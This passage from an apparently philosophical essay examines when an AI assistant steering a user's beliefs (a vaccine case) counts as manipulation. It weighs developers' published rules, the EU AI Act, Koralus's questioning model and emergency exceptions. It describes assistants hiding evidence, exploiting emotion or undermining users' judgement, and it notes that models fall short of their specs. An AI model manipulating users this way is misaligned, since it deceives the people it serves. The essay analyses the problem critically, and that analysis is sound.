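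The opponent's figures can also be challenged, especially the 40%. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that AI systems rarely give signs that they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient isn't holding his breath and pause the scan, but a wrong answer from an assistant usually looks just like a right one. If users accepted 80% of the false claims, weighing the reasons would prevent only 10 errors and still make them miss 95 truths. So besides forbidding steering, a developer has to make the assistant give people something to check, such as sources they can open and a plain statement of what it is unsure about.

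Buijsman and colleagues also describe students who gave good feedback on each other's work with the help of AI prompts but did significantly worse once the researchers removed the prompts. If something similar happens to people who rely on an assistant's conclusions, steering could make them worse at catching errors, and a comparison made on the first day would make steering look better than it is.

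### What developers' rules and EU law require

Anthropic's rules for its assistant come close to forbidding all three routes, and they make no exception for true conclusions. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, which excludes route C. The honesty rules also cover false impressions created through true statements or selective emphasis. That fits route B if Dana thinks she has seen all the important evidence. On any of the routes, something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

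In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One of them is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. It may take a particular perspective if someone explicitly asks it to, but it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

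*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec about a user who is about to send an angry email. The passage lets the model point out that he could regret it, but the model mustn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. An assistant on route B makes much the same mistake when it predicts how Dana would react to the fourth report and then acts as if she had already read it and reacted badly.

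Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI left its "red line" principles unchanged. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) commits to not letting anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The rules leave a gap, because businesses that build products on a model can also ask it to take a perspective, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about those instructions. A vaccine manufacturer could set up an assistant to argue its side, and Dana would have no reason to expect a one-sided case unless the product included a disclosure.

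Written rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but Anthropic still warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

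European law asks a different question. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several other things are true:

- The technique aims at distorting people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
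- It causes them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

If the assistant takes route C, the ban probably doesn't apply. If Dana changes her mind about the vaccine but does nothing, she hasn't taken a decision. If she gets vaccinated, she has taken one, but a safe vaccine is unlikely to do her significant harm. Route D might come closer to breaking the ban if the attack on her judgement seriously damaged her mental health. In Dunne and Kotsonis's terms, the Act forbids certain harms, while the developers' rules also forbid some wrongs that leave people no worse off, so a company could obey the Act and still wrong Dana.

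### Koralus's proposal

Koralus wants assistants to behave like good philosophy tutors. A good tutor makes sure that a student has considered the main questions about a subject and that his view holds up against them. She doesn't try to convert him to her own opinions, and a new student may be unable to tell what those opinions are.

Koralus calls the aim "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. Roughly, a person's judgement is in equilibrium if no question from a suitable range would lead them to change it. In his example, a man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant. He would choose the same meal after an hour's thought, so his quick choice is in equilibrium. But if the delivery app shows him a large sign about what is most popular, he may worry about missing out and order something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection.

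This gives a test for Dana's belief. After route C, a friend could undo it by asking what the opponents' manners have to do with the vaccine. After route B, the friend could unsettle it by asking whether there is any evidence on the other side. After route A, Dana could answer both questions. Koralus also thinks that when someone reaches a view by answering a good question, the view is her own, no matter who asked, so the assistant could help Dana a great deal without taking over her thinking.

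But questions can be as selective as reports. Koralus says that the tutor's own view will guide which questions she explores, and an assistant could ask Dana only the questions that the vaccine's supporters can answer well. He recognises that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and his remedy is to require the assistant to seek the truth itself. That seems right, but a developer would still have to check that the assistant chose its questions fairly, which is no easier than checking its choice of evidence.

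A second difficulty is that a false belief can be in equilibrium too. A tutor can be content with a student's disagreement about free will, but a doctor can't be content when a patient's considered view about insulin is mistaken. Koralus would also let users choose which communities' questions their assistants draw on. He has communities of truth-seekers in mind, but Dana might think that description fits a group of anti-vaccine campaigners.

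The proposal could also be tiresome. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together doesn't want a tutorial. Koralus allows for this, since he wants the system to keep mental effort low and accepts that people can't consider every question. As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could give its answer and main reason, mention the best question one could raise against that answer, and let the user decide whether to go further.

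### Hard cases

A warm tone, like a readable typeface, gives Dana no evidence about vaccines, but it can work like an enabling nudge if it keeps a frightened person reading. A developer could test this by presenting good and bad arguments in both warm and neutral tones. Suppose that in a neutral tone, 60% of people accept a good argument and 20% accept a bad one. If warmth raises these figures to 70% and 20%, it is helping people take in the good argument. If it raises them to 70% and 30%, it is persuading people regardless of whether the argument is good.

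A vivid true story is more dangerous. Suppose the assistant describes a man of Dana's age who died of the disease the vaccine prevents. The story can help her understand what the disease is like, which a death rate can't. But it doesn't show how common such deaths are, and Victor's doctor misled him by letting him judge frequency from a story. The assistant should therefore give the death rate next to the story. It should also be willing to tell her about someone who had a severe side effect, and to say how common that side effect is.

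Breakey allows a persuader to give better evidence more prominence, but an assistant that leads with its strongest evidence can still hide the rest, because many people stop reading. If four users in five read only the first paragraph, most of them will miss an inconvenient report in the sixth, and a developer who knows this can't claim that the answer was complete. The assistant can mention the report in the first paragraph without explaining it there.

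Suppose a user has taken far too many painkillers, feels fine and has decided that he doesn't need a hospital. The assistant should tell him at once that he could be in serious danger even though he feels well, and that he needs emergency help now. It can leave out anything that would slow him down. This isn't route B, because the omitted details aren't reasons to stay away from the hospital. If the warning frightens him, his fear is proportionate to the danger.

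It is harder to say what the assistant may do if he still refuses. According to a commentary in Lawfare, Anthropic leaves Claude to weigh values such as autonomy and harm prevention. If manipulation is only a pro tanto wrong, saving his life could outweigh it, and Breakey's exception for rare and urgent cases fits this case as well as any.

A developer has to write one rule to cover every conversation that looks like an emergency. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an emergency, and the system wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 100. A million conversations would then include 100 emergencies and about 10,000 false alarms. A rule that allowed manipulation whenever the system detected an emergency would mostly affect people who weren't in one. Urgent, honest advice does those people far less harm than manipulation.

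Finally, Dana might ask the assistant to make the best case for the vaccine. She then expects one side, so leaving out the fourth report no longer deceives her. OpenAI's rules allow this because she has explicitly asked. Anthropic treats arguing a side on request as a "performative assertion", which Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Like playing devil's advocate, it isn't a sincere statement of the speaker's own view.

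But by asking for a one-sided argument, she hasn't agreed to invented evidence or to attacks on her judgement. If she simply asks the next day whether the vaccine is safe, she should get the full account. She could also ask for more than argument, as a smoker might ask for gruesome reminders whenever he wants a cigarette. Enoch would say that this still slightly reduces the smoker's autonomy, but it is hard to see whom the smoker could blame. He would have someone to blame if his insurance company had made the request for him.

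### Questions for a designer or reviewer

Someone checking an assistant's answers can ask the following questions in order. The first few will clear most ordinary answers.

1. Does the user know what kind of answer she is getting? If she asked for one side, or the product plainly tells her that it argues for one, Breakey would have little objection to what it leaves out. Enoch would still see some loss of autonomy if the assistant used a nudge, even a disclosed one.
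2. How often is the assistant right about questions like this, and does it hold back when it doesn't know? For Grundmann, the answer largely settles whether steered users can gain knowledge. Evidentialists would say that even a perfect record isn't enough if the user's belief rests on a compliment.
3. Has the assistant left out anything the user would want to weigh? To answer this, the reviewer needs an independent list of the main evidence on both sides.
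4. Would the same technique work as well for a false conclusion? One can test this by keeping the tone, the story or the compliment and changing the claim. Piedrahita and Vermaire would suspect a nudge if belief rose about as much. Levy would first ask whether users were sensibly treating the presentation as a recommendation.
5. Can the user check the answer, and will she still trust her own judgement afterwards? Koralus would ask whether her belief could survive the obvious questions. If the assistant has made her doubt her competence, Abramson would want to know whether anything like a gaslighter's aim lay behind it, while Kirk-Giannini would not require one.
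6. Does the technique infringe a right that one can state without mentioning manipulation, such as the right not to be misled? If it doesn't, Gibert would say that the manipulation wrongs nobody. Parmer would still ask for a special justification.
7. If the answer fails any of these tests, is there an emergency, has the assistant already tried an honest explanation, and will somebody tell the user afterwards what it did? Breakey would make exceptions only in rare and urgent cases. Someone who judges by results alone would make more of them, but would have to count the false alarms and use the assistant's error rate for this kind of question, which may be much worse than its average.
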